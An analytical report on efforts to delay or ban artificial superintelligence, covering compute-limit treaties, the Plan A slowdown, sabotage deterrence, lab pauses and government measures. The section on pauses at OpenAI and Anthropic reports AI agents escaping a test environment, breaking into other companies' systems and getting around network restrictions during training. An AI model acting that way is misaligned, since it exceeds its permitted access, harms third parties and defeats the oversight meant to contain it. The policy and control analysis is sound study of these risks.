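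Geoengineering could reduce global warming at a cost of $1–10 billion, with benefits of perhaps $1–10 trillion a year, but climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Their opposition partly sustains itself, because critics object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. Such norms can weaken quickly, though. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

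Ethics boards lean towards refusing medical trials, even when delay does great harm, mainly because they get blamed for approving a trial that kills someone but get hardly any credit for approving one that saves thousands. If the review boards in ASI-PATH had the same incentives, they might be stricter than their critics expect.

AI Impacts gives one main reason its cases may not show strong resistance to temptation. The benefits to society were enormous, but it isn't clear that any company or government could have kept much of them. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more.

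### How AI differs

| Technology | Who expects to gain | Cost of a serious attempt | How easily outsiders notice | Where restraint failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Billions of dollars | Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Ten states built them |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Within reach of a private clinic | Hard to notice before a birth | No verified case |
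| Germline editing | Some parents and clinics | Within reach of one laboratory | Hard to notice before a birth | Three children in China |
| ASI | Companies, investors and governments | Unknown, probably billions at present | Data centres are visible, but their purpose isn't | |

The high cost of a serious attempt makes ASI easier to control than cloning or germline editing, at least for now, but its commercial value makes it harder to control than either of these or nuclear weapons. Each step towards ASI has produced something that customers will pay for, whereas a partly built nuclear weapon has no market. AI is also a poor fit for each of the conditions that, as Maas notes, made past restraint easier: a long road ahead, an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, and ownership of the technology by a single institution.

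Verification is harder too. Neighbours and inspectors soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction. AI Impacts observes that a data centre training a dangerous AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Stopping sales may also achieve less than it did with nuclear power. Fewer new plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, whereas an AI company can keep improving a model it never releases.

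Partial success is also less useful with ASI than with nuclear power. Preventing half of all nuclear power stations would prevent about half of their waste, but a single ASI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Developers have a personal reason to hold back from building ASI, because one that escaped control could kill them too. In the cases that AI Impacts looks for, the harm would have fallen mainly on other people.

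### Proposals for a ban

For years, few of the people worried about AI proposed slowing it down. That changed around the time Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, according to a later review of the essay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer agreed to the pause.

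The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this is a ban, not another temporary pause. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice.

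The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence closely resemble those of the 2015 statement on germline editing, which a single scientist ignored within three years. The superintelligence statement signals to politicians that a ban would have support, but it doesn't specify a technical limit or who would enforce it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives many of those details. MIRI has long warned that ASI would probably cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. The limit is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip.

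- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone can train freely.

The agreement would limit training compute to about a quarter of what was used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be allowed.

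Nobody could keep the computing power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside monitored buildings. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip manages 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A cheat would therefore need many hidden clusters to pass the upper limit quickly.

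The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, in under three years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a model like GPT-4, which took roughly 20 times as much computation. After ten years, it would match a run 59,000 times as large today. A limit on chips alone would therefore become less effective every year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Sudden breakthroughs are worse because they give no warning. By the same estimate, the transformer alone equalled about two years of progress.

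New ideas in AI research are harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. That might work against a large secret laboratory. It seems much less likely to stop a few researchers working out an idea on their own, though they would still need chips to test it.

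The agreement also has to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit the political will doesn't exist.

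In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also proposes limiting the computation used to run an AI, which matters if running a model for longer makes it more capable. He would build some of the limits into the chips, as phone makers do with security features, and make developers strictly liable for harm from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### A plan to wait until 2040

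The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence rather than forbid it. In July 2026 it published a scenario called Plan A, in which an agreement between the United States and China to slow down delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how it would work between governments that don't trust each other. Because few companies design and make advanced AI chips, the two governments could control new supplies. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, then move them to data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of all chips. They calculate that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence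 using those chips.

Companies would keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of top human experts and use their models to work on safety. Chips pile up during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had interrupted. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to address this risk. Each side could have a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

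The planners don't expect the deal to last forever. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and have now expired, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Better chips and algorithms would also make hidden projects easier. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from sharing a much more efficient algorithm. A contributor to the project suggests restricting chip supply more heavily instead, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

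Plan A's political obstacles look harder to overcome than its technical ones. A Semafor columnist compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside greed and personal interest. Axios' *First look* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo saying that a good recommendation is worth making even to an audience that probably won't listen. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If it were the only thing that could stop ASI before 2040, it would lower the chance of ASI by then by at most a fifth.

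### Deterrence by sabotage

Unlike inspections, sabotage doesn't require agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close could spy on the project, corrupt its training by cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this response, none would find it worthwhile to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

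The comparison is weakest on detection. Radar can show that a missile is on its way, but no comparable instrument can show that a training run is about to produce an ASI. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one. This kind of deterrence also does little to stop two rivals from approaching ASI at the same time, and an attack destroys computers but not the engineers' knowledge. Wang now runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

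### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Within a week of restarting, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

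A wider pause followed in September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the series continued.

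Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Earlier in the year it had weakened its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

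These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice. But the companies paused each time in response to a particular accident, and they wanted to fix their security rather than to avoid ASI. The pauses were also short. At an annual hazard of 2%, even a complete worldwide halt of two weeks would avoid less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able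 to Pace* that the signatories want to be able to slow down later and aren't asking anyone to do so now.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts see competition as the reason for the appeal to Washington. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral body to hold everyone to the same rules and check that they comply. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" themselves. Unless the government approved it, such an agreement could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit output.

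### What governments have done

The US government has already interfered with particular models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

The Forecasting Research Institute had just surveyed its panel about such measures. In the survey, which closed on 10 June, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The order to Anthropic didn't count because the models were already public. The delay to GPT-5.6 comes closer to meeting the definition, and the institute said it would keep watching it.

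None of these percentages is the chance that a government stops ASI, because a company could obey an order not to release a model and still use it to develop the next one. If that led to an ASI inside the company's data centre, people would have built superintelligence despite the restriction.

Binding laws in the European Union, California and New York also do not forbid anyone to build an ASI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

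On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on what the companies may build. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

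Diplomacy has so far produced regular talks. After Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing calls the talks simply an AI dialogue. The reporting channel could make an accident less likely to lead to war, and arms control has often begun with modest contacts, but these steps still fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

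### Delay and prevention

A temporary halt can only postpone ASI, unless something about the world changes in the meantime. The table uses the hazard formula to show how much difference a halt makes. It assumes an annual hazard of 2% without a halt, and no chance of ASI while a halt or treaty holds. Each halt begins at the end of 2026.

| Policy | ASI by the end of 2050 | ASI by the end of 2100 |
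|---|---|---|
| No halt | 38% | 78% |
| Ten-year halt, then 2% a year | 25% | 73% |
| Thirty-year halt, then 2% a year | 0% | 59% |
| Treaty with a 5% chance of collapse each year, then 2% a year | 17% | 64% |
| Ten-year halt, then 1% a year | 13% | 47% |
| Ten-year halt, then 4% a year | 44% | 93% |

A ten-year worldwide halt removes ten of the 74 years, so the chance by 2100 is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. That is a small reduction for such a long halt. The effect is much larger for nearer dates, and the chance by 2050 falls by about a third.

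The chance by 2100 depends more on what happens after a halt than on the halt itself. During a halt, governments might build up inspections, chip registers and public support that outlast it. If these cut the later hazard to 1% a year, the chance by 2100 falls to 47%. Most of that reduction comes from the lower rate, since a 1% hazard from the start, with no halt, gives 52%.

The hazard could also be higher after a halt than before it. If chip factories keep running and theorists keep working, developers will have far more chips and research to use when the halt ends. If the hazard after a ten-year halt is above about 2.3% a year, ASI by 2100 becomes more likely than it would have been without the halt. MIRI's ban on research and Plan A's kill switches are meant to address this danger.

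Most of these proposals also allow people to build ASI eventually. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its ban, and Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last only until ASI is safe to develop, which might take decades. Plan A sets a provisional end date for its pause but allows the pause to continue if nobody has solved the safety problem. If Plan A went as written, the chance of ASI would be zero before 2040 and 100% by 2100.
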